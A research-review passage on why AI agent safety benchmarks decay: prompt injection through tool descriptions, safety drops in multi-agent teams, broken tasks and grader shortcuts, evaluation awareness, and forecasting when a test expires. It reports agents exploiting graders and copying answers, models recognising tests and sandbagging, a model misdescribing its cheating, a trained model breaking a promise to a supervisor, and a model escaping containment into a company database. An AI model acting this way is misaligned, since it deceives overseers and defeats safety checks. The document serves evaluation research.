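The first tool-using agents called functions from a fixed list that a developer had written. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test such agents. Agents in AgentDojo read only text, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggested a future extension to agents that also process images.

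Shared tool protocols let an agent connect to tools written by strangers. The best known is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent reads a description of each tool before using it, so a tool's author can hide instructions there. The MCPTox benchmark tests this attack on real MCP servers.

An agent with a browser can reach any website, and one with a desktop can use any program a person can. BrowserART tests whether browser agents carry out harmful requests, and OS-Harm tests the safety of agents that operate a desktop. Lasting memory lets an attack work long after the agent has read the malicious text. Agent Security Bench includes attacks on memory, but its tasks take only one step (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *AgentDyn*), so it is poorly suited to testing whether a malicious instruction persists from one session to the next.

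The way a team of agents divides its work can cause harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) builds on Shen and colleagues' earlier comparison of agent teams with single agents.

| Interface | Early prominent example | Safety test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function calls | OpenAI's function calling, June 2023 | InjecAgent, March 2024 | 9 months |
| Shared tool protocols | MCP, November 2024 | MCPTox, August 2025 | 9 months |
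| Browsers | OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | BrowserART, October 2024 | Test came 3 months earlier |
| Full desktops | Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | OS-Harm, June 2025 | 8 months |
| Lasting memory | ChatGPT's memory, February 2024 | Agent Security Bench, October 2024 | 8 months |
| Teams of agents | AutoGen, August 2023 | Shen and colleagues' comparison, April 2026 | 32 months |

These gaps are rough and tend to look longer than they were, because each starts at the launch of one product or framework, when few people were using it, and ends at a test that may not have been the first of its kind. The browser test probably came early because researchers had been building web agents for years before companies sold them. Still, a typical gap of eight or nine months is long compared with the 17 months that models took to reach 90% on MMLU-Pro.

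Tests can also leave out kinds of harm that agents could do through the old interfaces. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) lists eight ways an agent can harm the organisation that deploys it. By the paper's count, AgentHarm covers four partly and none fully, and AgentDojo covers one fully and four partly. Neither covers leaks about sensitive business relationships, such as client lists or merger talks. AgentHarm was designed mainly around criminals who use agents against other people, so a good score on it was never strong evidence about harm to the organisation deploying the agent.

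### The same attack by another route

Even a small change of interface can reorder models. In the study described earlier, Sakib and colleagues moved the same attacks from the data a tool returns, the usual route, to the tool's description, and 35 of the 78 pairs of models changed order. About 39 would be expected to change if the two rankings were unrelated. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on these pairs, is only 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking on the usual route is therefore almost no help in predicting the ranking on the other.

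Some of these reversals could be chance, since several models faced only 175 attacks on each route. When Sakib and colleagues resampled the results, the share of reversed pairs ranged from 39.7% to 52.6%, so the rankings disagree a lot even if chance plays a part. The usual ranking is a better guide to the worst case. Only 15 pairs changed order between the usual ranking and one based on each model's worse route, mainly because the data route was already worse for many models.

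GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks when they were placed in data returned by tools. The same attacks succeeded between 18% and 41% of the time, depending on the set of tasks, when placed in tool descriptions. Gemini-3-Flash was the only other model with an average attack success rate below 10% for returned data, and it was even more vulnerable than GPT-5.4 to attacks in tool descriptions. One possible reason is that the models were trained against known attacks, since the standard tests put their attacks in returned data.

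A model's weaker route tends to be the same across different kinds of task. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks to predict which route would be worse on the fourth, and were right 76.9% of the time (95% interval: 59.6% to 92.3%). They found no comparable pattern across model families. Testers can therefore learn something about a model's weaker route from a few kinds of task, but they have to test models from other families separately.

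Defences can also fail to carry over from one attack channel to another. On the banking tasks, repeating the user's request after each tool call cut the success rate of attacks through returned data from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%. Hiding the tools that a task didn't seem to need stopped both kinds of attack, but it also cut the share of user tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

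### What AgentDyn adds to AgentDojo

A user in AgentDojo might ask an agent to pay a bill saved in a file. Before it starts, the agent can plan to read the file and then send the money. A defence can do well on such tasks by fixing the plan at the start and blocking any action outside it. Li and colleagues (not the *EvoSafeHarness* team) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

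Real work often requires an agent to depart from its plan and follow instructions that did not come from the user. For example, a bank may stop a payment and email the customer a one-time code, so the agent has to open the mailbox and follow the bank's instruction. A defence that ignores every outside instruction will block the payment as well as attacks.

All 60 of AgentDyn's user tasks require this kind of replanning and contain at least one helpful instruction from a third party. They cover shopping, GitHub and daily life. Li and colleagues combine them with attackers' goals to make 560 cases. The tasks average 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 and 1.4 in AgentDojo. AgentDyn also lets attackers write only where an outsider plausibly could. On one web page, for example, AgentDojo puts the malicious text in the owner's words, while AgentDyn puts it in an advertisement.

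Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of AgentDyn's tasks when there was no attack, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. Filtering its tools in advance cut the attack success rate to 4%, but also cut task completion to 8%. With CaMeL, it completed no tasks, because CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the work starts. A defence called DRIFT did better, with 30% of tasks completed and under 1% of attacks successful, but that was still far fewer tasks than GPT-4o completed without a defence.

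Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injected instructions, kept much more of its usefulness. It completed 55% of the tasks on AgentDyn, but its attack success rate was 9.0%, up from 1.9% on AgentDojo. The original Llama had an attack success rate of 11.9% on AgentDyn but completed only 10% of the tasks, so some attacks probably failed because the model couldn't carry them out. The training may therefore have helped more than the drop from 11.9% to 9.0% suggests.

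Li and colleagues told the agents to finish their tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents had often stopped to ask. This could make them look less safe than they would be in use, since asking first helps protect against injected instructions and many real agents do it.

### From one agent to a team

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, all built on the same model. In the team, a project manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which could not message one another. The first job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

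The agents' safety goal is to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and their business goal is to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, meeting the safety goal means treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents cannot meet both goals, so their program shows how they trade one off against the other. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches.

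The second job is to build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The most popular articles are mostly misinformation, and the safety score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points the team's average safety score was below the single agent's.

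| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

For Mythos Preview, the sepsis result amounts to about 16 more missed cases among the 28 patients with sepsis. The same model had the smallest gap on the news task. The right margin differs between tasks even for one model, so a company cannot test one agent and subtract a fixed margin to allow for teamwork.

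Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts to look for a cause. In teams, each agent tended to stick to its own part of the work. Agents in teams were also less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the average sepsis gap but only 16% of the news gap. This doesn't establish that the behaviours caused the gaps, because the researchers assigned the set-ups at random but only observed the behaviours.

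Group chats and peer review between agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification first. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. A result for one team may therefore not apply even to another team of the same model that organises its work differently.

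The study cannot show how common such gaps are. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the sepsis and news tasks because earlier work had found a gap on them, and they tested only Anthropic's models. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models. Still, the drop on the sepsis task was at least 35 points for three of the five models, which is strong evidence against assuming that a single agent's result holds for a team.

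### When the environment changes

Tests can also decay when the agent and its interface stay the same but the websites and programs around them change. OSWorld, released in April 2024, has 369 tasks in real desktop programs and websites. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the benchmark's makers repaired it 15 months later. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. The makers had already spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release.

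Some problems had been there from the start, such as ambiguous instructions and graders that rejected valid solutions. Others came from changes on the web. One task required a data file that speedtest.net no longer offered. The car-rental site Budget.com had added a bot check, and tasks involving future bookings had stopped working as time passed. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, eight tasks that use Google Drive may also fail during set-up because of network changes.

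Broken tasks in a dangerous-capability test make agents look weaker and can lead testers to rule out a capability that an agent has. In a test of injected instructions, they can make agents look safer, because an agent stuck at a login page never reads the malicious text behind it. Dong and colleagues found that the rate of broken tasks varied widely between benchmarks. Broken tasks caused 5 of the 23 failures they audited on AssistantBench, which uses the live web, and none of the 24 they audited on WorkArena, which uses a business software platform.

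Repairing a test makes its old scores harder to compare with new ones. Epoch AI found that the July 2025 update changed most of OSWorld's task instructions, and that about 10% have changed again since. The best score rose from about 12% in 2024 to 60.8% in July 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a best score of 90.2% as of August 2026, well above the 72% that people achieved on the original version. Agents clearly improved a lot, but we would need to run the old agents on the new tasks to know how much the repairs contributed.

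The action space can also differ between two runs of the same test. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports on an agent that used both a mouse and typed system commands on OSWorld's successor, while the main official baselines mostly used the graphical interface. This makes their scores hard to compare. It also limits what safety evidence can be reused, because an agent that can type commands can delete thousands of files in one step, and evidence that a mouse-only agent is careful is of little use in judging that risk.

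That successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the repaired OSWorld but 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.3% on a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own copies of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, to keep its tasks from changing. The copies stay the same while the real sites change, so the tasks keep working but gradually become less like the work agents do. This decline is harder to notice than a broken task. Using copies is probably a good choice for comparing agents, which requires a stable test, but a worse one for supporting claims about how an agent will behave on today's web.

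Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) keep collecting new tasks from real businesses for *xbench*. One of their tests asks agents to find online influencers for an advertising campaign. Influencers can suddenly become famous or stop posting, so the best answer changes and the test has to change too.

A company may also replace an agent product and withdraw the old version, so testers can no longer run that version on the latest tasks. The old and new versions may then never have attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues propose an index that would keep scores comparable over time.

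### Whether good conduct carries over

Falling coverage matters only if agents behave worse where nobody has tested them. If hᵤ equals hₜ, the test stays accurate even if it covers little of an agent's use. A person who refuses to email a confidential invoice to a stranger would probably also refuse to upload it through a browser, and a well-trained model might have learned an equally general rule.

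Sakib and colleagues found that the median model's worse route was barely worse than the usual one. The mean difference was 9.1 percentage points, but it fell to 2.1 without GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash.

Newer models also resisted most attacks on AgentDyn's less familiar tasks. The standard attack succeeded 0.4% of the time against GPT-5-mini, 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% against GPT-5.1. Attacks written for specific scenarios raised these rates only to 2.1%, 3.0% and 5.6%. The models still completed between 49% and 68% of their users' tasks under those attacks, so incompetence can't explain most of their resistance. However, Li and colleagues suspect that newer models were trained on the standard attack, and they describe their own attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

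Zhang and Jiang tested a safety filter that checks an agent's actions using fixed rules and a language model's judgement. It caught all 176 harmful scenarios from AgentHarm but only 4 of 27 injection tasks from AgentDojo, where the tools were different. A general language model with no special rules caught 62.7% on AgentHarm and 59.3% on AgentDojo, which suggests that general judgement carries over better than rules tied to particular tools. With only 27 tasks, though, the AgentDojo figure could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 75%, and the model was judging actions rather than choosing them.

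Good behavior therefore seems to carry over for many models, but the exceptions are large and don't show up in the old score. If 70% of the attacks on GPT-5.4 came through tool descriptions, about 21% of all attacks would succeed, while the usual test would still show an attack success rate of 0%.

Exceptions this large take few attempts to find once someone tries the new route. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded against GPT-5.4 29% of the time on average, and at that rate ten independent attacks would have had about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

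## When agents exploit or recognise the test

A test can also stop working because agents become better at getting round it, even if their tools and surroundings stay the same. A strong agent may find a flaw in the grader that weaker agents never reached, look up the answers during the test, or realise that the test's mailbox is fake.

### Flaws that weak agents never find

Suppose an agent solves a task in the intended way with probability h and, when it can't, finds a shortcut to full marks with probability e. Its expected score is

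S = h + (1 − h) × e

An agent that solves 20% of the tasks and never finds a shortcut scores 20%. If its successor solves 30% and finds a shortcut for half of the rest, it scores 65%, and 35 of the 45 points it gained come from shortcuts. Testers who checked the test with the first agent would have seen nothing wrong, because that agent was too weak to find the shortcuts and they didn't affect its score.

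In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a score supports a claim about a skill only if agents need that skill to get the score. This depends on everything between the task and the score, including the files an agent can read, the websites it can reach, the feedback it gets and the way the grader awards marks. The score is still valid if an agent opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it. A score can also mislead when the agent isn't trying to cheat, as when one benchmark's grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

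Shao and colleagues used a language model to examine the records of 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. They found misleading scores in 331 of 494 runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the paper a problem came from and copied its solution, and in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab. On the other 13 benchmarks, they found misleading scores in only 76 of 1,855 runs (about 4%), even though the researchers had picked the runs from five of those benchmarks because they looked suspicious. Misleading scores therefore seem to be common on a few benchmarks and uncommon on most.

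The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed. GPT-5.5 passed 59% of its 480 runs and Kimi-k2.6 passed 44%. Without the passes flagged as misleading, the rates fall to about 21% and 13%. The two models stay in the same order, but the original rates greatly overstate how many research problems they can solve by themselves. The lower figures are rough because, in a hand-checked sample, the audit missed 9 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. Some agents that copied might also have solved the problem without doing so.

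Five cases also had a score without the shortcut for comparison. In these, the shortcut had raised the score by between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because these are individual cases, they indicate how large the inflation can get but not its typical size.

Copying makes a score misleading if the score is meant to show that an agent can work out a solution alone. But if an agent completes a dangerous task by finding published instructions, a criminal using the same agent could do that too, so the score reflects a real capability. The exception is when the answer exists only because the task is a test. For example, the solution to a hacking contest may be online, but instructions for breaking into a particular company's network usually aren't.

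Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the agents, tasks or graders change, because a stronger agent can discover shortcuts that earlier ones didn't use. Their own data support this only weakly, because the share of misleading passes was about the same for both models on Frontier Science (65.0% and 69.7%). Better evidence comes from a benchmark that researchers re-examined after agents had nearly mastered it.

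### CORE-Bench after saturation

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published study's results by running its code. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets only the code, the data and a short introductory file. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists scores of 33.3% for GPT-4.1, 26.7% for GPT-5 and 6.7% for DeepSeek R1, all using the benchmark's own scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini later submitted an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code that scored close to the maximum after some grading errors were corrected by hand.

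In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then went through the records of the best agents' runs. They found that 15 of the 45 tasks had errors, such as a wrong answer key, a badly worded question or no possible solution. They also found that an agent could pass 20 of the tasks without reproducing anything, typically by reading the answer from results already stored in the files. Both problems had been hard to notice because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

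CORE-Bench v1.1 repairs or removes the faulty tasks and adds ten new ones, for a total of 39. Scores did not fall, so the agents had apparently learned to do the tasks rather than relying mainly on shortcuts. Of 20 combinations of model, settings and scaffold, the best scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%, missing one task.

Nadgir and colleagues also built CORE-Bench OOD, an out-of-distribution suite of 19 tasks, to check whether the skill carries over to other fields. Most of the tasks come from engineering and physics, while the original covered computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Twelve agents scored between 84.2% and 100%. This is encouraging, but with so few tasks even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. The last round of cleaning may also have raised the scores a little, because it targeted tasks that agents had failed, so faulty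 tasks that they passed were more likely to stay in.

CORE-Bench v1.1 can no longer rank the best agents by accuracy, but it still shows large differences between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, with 100%, but solved only 82.1% in OpenCode, another scaffold. Testers who had tried GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that it couldn't do about half of the tasks, although it solved every task in at least one scaffold. GPT-5, which had scored 26.7% on CORE-Bench Hard, reached 84.6% on v1.1 in Codex CLI. The model was the same, but the tasks had changed as well as the scaffold, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

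Equal scores can also hide different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Across all the failures, CORE-Agent most often computed the wrong quantity, while OpenCode more often ran out of time or failed to install the software it needed. Agents that found the cause of a fault and fixed it succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that rewrote the original code instead.

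The agents also still differ in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4%, the same as GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, and cost about 60% less. Repeated runs showed that five agents judged their own answers poorly, which their accuracy had hidden. They succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, so it would not help a person decide which answers to check.

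Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised trial to see how much an agent helps a person. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 50 sessions. They used GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI in 25 sessions, and in the other 25 they could search the web but not use generative AI. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The real difference is probably larger, because five sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit and no sessions with it did. In 19 of its 25 sessions, the agent finished the job alone after a person started it, so the time people spent working probably fell by much more than half.

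The participants were also authors of the study and knew when they had an agent, which could have affected how hard they tried. Nobody could fully check whether the reproductions were correct, because the only reference was the papers' own results. Still, a trial like this measures how much an agent speeds up a person, which can't be determined from a near-perfect score. That is often what matters for misuse, where the person has bad intentions.

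### SWE-bench Verified and false ceilings

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known test of coding agents. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a checked selection of the real software bugs in SWE-bench. In February 2026, 18 months later, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

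Tests that reject correct solutions lower an agent's score only slightly while the agent is weak. If an agent can solve a share h of the tasks, and a share b of the tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, its score is h × (1 − b). Suppose b is 15%. An agent that can solve 20% of the tasks scores 17%, only three points too low. An agent that can solve 95% scores about 81%, and one that can solve everything scores 85%. As agents improve, their scores bunch up just below 85%, so a limit set by the grader looks like a limit on the agents' ability.

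Scores are harder to interpret when a model has seen the original fix for a bug in training. It may reproduce details that the grader wrongly requires, and so pass a task that rejects other correct solutions. In the example, only such a model could score above 85%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memorisation more than programming ability.

Agents can also find the original fix during the test. Shao and colleagues looked at 106 suspicious runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that 23 had earned credit through a public answer. Because these runs were chosen for looking suspicious, we can't infer how common this is, but a model can benefit from a published answer without having seen it in training.

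A false ceiling is especially dangerous in a safety test. If a company planned to add safeguards once a model scored 90%, but skill alone could earn at most 85%, the company would keep reporting that its models were below the threshold, however capable they became.

### Answers on the live web

The problem is greater for tests that let agents search the web. BrowseComp, for example, asks agents to find obscure facts online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the test's answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software, where an agent can come across them in ordinary search results. In some cases, Opus 4.6 also recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

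*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents began to recognise the test only after processing roughly 30 million tokens. A bigger token budget brings out more of what an agent can do, but it also gives the agent more time to find a way around the task. When a score rises with the budget, testers therefore have to read some of the runs to find out whether the agent solved the task or got around it.

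Leaks on the web can also affect models that finished training before the leak. A two-year-old model tested again today may score higher than it did at first because more of the answers are online. This makes it harder to use old models as a fixed point of comparison. Blocking web access would solve the problem for many tests, but not for BrowseComp, which tests web searching.

Security tests age quickly for similar reasons. People publish detailed accounts of known flaws, so an agent can look them up or learn them in training. Software makers also fix these flaws, and new kinds appear. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers kept using intrusion-detection data sets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although these had become obsolete within two years.

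### Containment has a limited life too

The environment used to test an agent's hacking skills must be harder to escape than the target is to break into, or the agent may attack the test instead. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had left its isolated environment during an internal safety test and got into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). Nobody noticed at the time. The same model failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, so those failures were a poor guide to what it could do elsewhere. Containment that held weaker agents may not hold their successors, and Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend testing it repeatedly against the agents it is supposed to contain.

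### How often models recognise a test

In a propensity test, an agent can score well even when the grader has no flaws if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, says his team first saw spontaneous cases in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mentioned being tested in perhaps 1% or 2% of runs. The rate later reached 20.6%. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

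Anthropic uses a stricter measure. It examines a model's internal activity and counts a run only if the model treats the situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit runs met this standard for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with Hobbhahn's, since the tests were different and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The post also criticises Anthropic, with some justification, for saying very little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

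Models can develop this ability without being trained for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this kind of reasoning grew during training meant to improve a model's capabilities. It is also getting harder to spot. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, another forum post, notes that Claude Mythos sometimes behaved as if it knew about a test with no sign of this in its written reasoning. Searching that reasoning for words like "test" therefore gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests.

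### What recognition does to a score

Let w be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, r the rate of harm in those runs, and u the rate of harm in the rest. The measured rate is

M = w × r + (1 − w) × u

If the model believes that real work is real, u is the rate we want to know. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts agents to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

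Suppose a model cheats on 7% of the tests it recognises (r) and 34% of those it doesn't (u). If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured cheating rate is 33.5%. If it recognises 43%, the measured rate falls to 22.4%. A developer comparing two such models would see an apparent improvement, although both cheat equally often in real use.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how much harm a test can miss because models recognise it. Since r can't be below zero, u is at most M/(1 − w). If a model recognises 43% of tests, its real rate of harm is at most 1.75 times the measured one. At 95%, it could be up to 20 times as high. A propensity test can therefore still be useful after models begin to recognise it. But this limit assumes that testers notice every case of recognition, and that recognised and unrecognised tests are otherwise alike. If models mainly recognise the scenarios with the strongest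 temptations, the remaining runs reveal little about how they handle strong temptation.

The result for Fable 5.2 is tentative. It comes from a few days' work on a single task, which peralice chose as likely to show the change. On a programming task with a weak grader, the model exploited the grader anyway. It also described some of its solutions incorrectly, so its cheating at first looked like honest work that the grader had misjudged.

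### Awareness can make models look worse

Early findings suggested that models behave better when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it misbehave more. If awareness always had this effect, evaluators could easily correct for it.

But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

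Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its objective changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or false. This may also explain why one sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since that sentence mentioned a benchmark and also stated that it measured behaviour.

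Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion about Gemini, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. Gemini didn't reliably behave better when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. When it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest, it took more unethical actions, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the intended solution.

In another experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader by training copies of an unfinished version of o3 on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task even by lying, and others learned that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, although it couldn't finish its task without doing so. 钛媒体 reports that the first group broke the promise 87% of the time and the second group 9%. A model like this can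 score well on an honesty test and still lie in a job where it expects to be rewarded for results.

Awareness alone therefore doesn't show that a model is hiding bad behaviour, or even that it behaves differently in tests. A model that recognises every test may act the same way in real use, but awareness removes the reason to assume that it does. To rely on a good score, evaluators need separate evidence that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the purpose it infers for the test.

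O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* points out that a model that recognises a dangerous-capability test may deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Failing the test then can't rule out the capability.

### Checks outside the test

OpenAI no longer relies on fixed tests alone. Its *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, lists three kinds of evidence: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of what models do during training and in use, and adversarial audits to find failures the other checks missed. The company treats evaluation awareness as one limit of its fixed tests.

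*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations from a recent release, removes identifying details, and uses their opening parts to see how a new model would respond. The new model has less reason to suspect a test, because people wrote the requests for their own purposes. The method can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. However, old conversations can't include uses that only the new model makes possible, so the method has the same problem with new action spaces as any other test.

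Monitoring real use avoids most of the problem of recognition, but it finds harm only once a model is in use, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison combines evidence from tests and real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two directly. If the gap stays about the same from one model to the next, testers can correct for it and keep using the old test. If it changes with each model, they will learn how far off a score was only after the model has been released.

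## Forecasting when a test will expire

A demanding test can take months to build. The AI Security Institute spent five months on Zero Energy. Testers therefore need a rough idea of when the current test will expire, so that they can start on a replacement well before then. They can extend the trend in the test's scores, place the test on a scale it shares with many others, or compare the length of its tasks with the length of tasks that agents can complete. All of these methods forecast growing capability, so they suit dangerous-capability tests much better than propensity tests.

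### Extending a test's own scores

The simplest forecast needs only the best score on the test at several dates. Scores usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling, so forecasters fit an S-curve:

score(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date when the best score reaches 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. The forecaster finds the values of k and t₀ that best fit the scores so far, then reads off the date when the curve crosses a chosen score, such as 90%. Converting each score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), turns the S-curve into a straight line, which makes this easy to do by hand.

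Suppose the best score was 5% six months ago and is 10% today. The log-odds have risen from −2.94 to −2.20, or about 0.125 a month. At that rate, they will reach 2.20, a score of 90%, in another 35 months. But if the test has 100 tasks, today's score has a standard error of three points. If the best agent had solved two fewer tasks, the forecast would be 55 months, and with two more solved, the forecast would be 26 months.

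Later scores are much more informative. If the best score goes from 40% to 58% in six months, the forecast is 15 months, and a two-point change in the later score only moves it to between 13 and 18 months. But by the time those scores are available, much of the test's useful life has passed.

Early scores can't show how high a test's ceiling, L, is. While scores are far below L, the curve is almost the same as L × exp(k(t − t₀)), which doesn't change if L doubles and t₀ moves later by ln 2/k. In the first example that shift is under six months, so the early scores can't show whether the test tops out at 45% or 90%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the same reason in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for not fitting S-curves to its own data, because small differences in early points lead to "wildly different asymptotes". Forecasters have to estimate the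 ceiling separately by checking the tasks. Epoch AI put ExploitGym's ceiling at 65%, so forecasting when models will reach 90% on it would be meaningless.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested such forecasts on 38 models and six benchmarks, using only the data available at an earlier date to predict scores that were already known. Fitting an S-curve directly to the release dates of record-setting models gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 9.5 points when they extended the trend in Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers, and then converted the predicted rating into a benchmark score. It fell to 8.2 points when they replaced the ratings with a composite of other benchmarks.

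A general measure of ability probably helps because it uses far more data than one test can provide. But some of the backtests covered forecasts only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of a year or more.

### One scale for models and tests

Item response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use, places people and questions on the same scale. Applied to AI, it gives a model with capability C the following chance of solving a task with difficulty D:

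p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The chance is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the slope a determines how quickly it rises from there. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to whole benchmarks, so that p is a model's score. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

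The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to newer data. Epoch AI sets its arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 a year in the original units (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 to 16 ECI points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is given the score of 130. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best models had improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

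To forecast a test's end, the tester needs its slope, its current best score and the yearly growth in capability, g. The time for the best score to rise from s₁ to s₂ is

years = [ln(s₂/(1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁/(1 − s₁))]/(a × g)

Going from 20% to 90% requires 3.58/a points of extra capability. With a slope of 0.1, that is 36 ECI points, or 2.6 years at 14 points a year. With a slope of 0.2, it is 18 points, or 1.3 years. (These slopes are only illustrations.)

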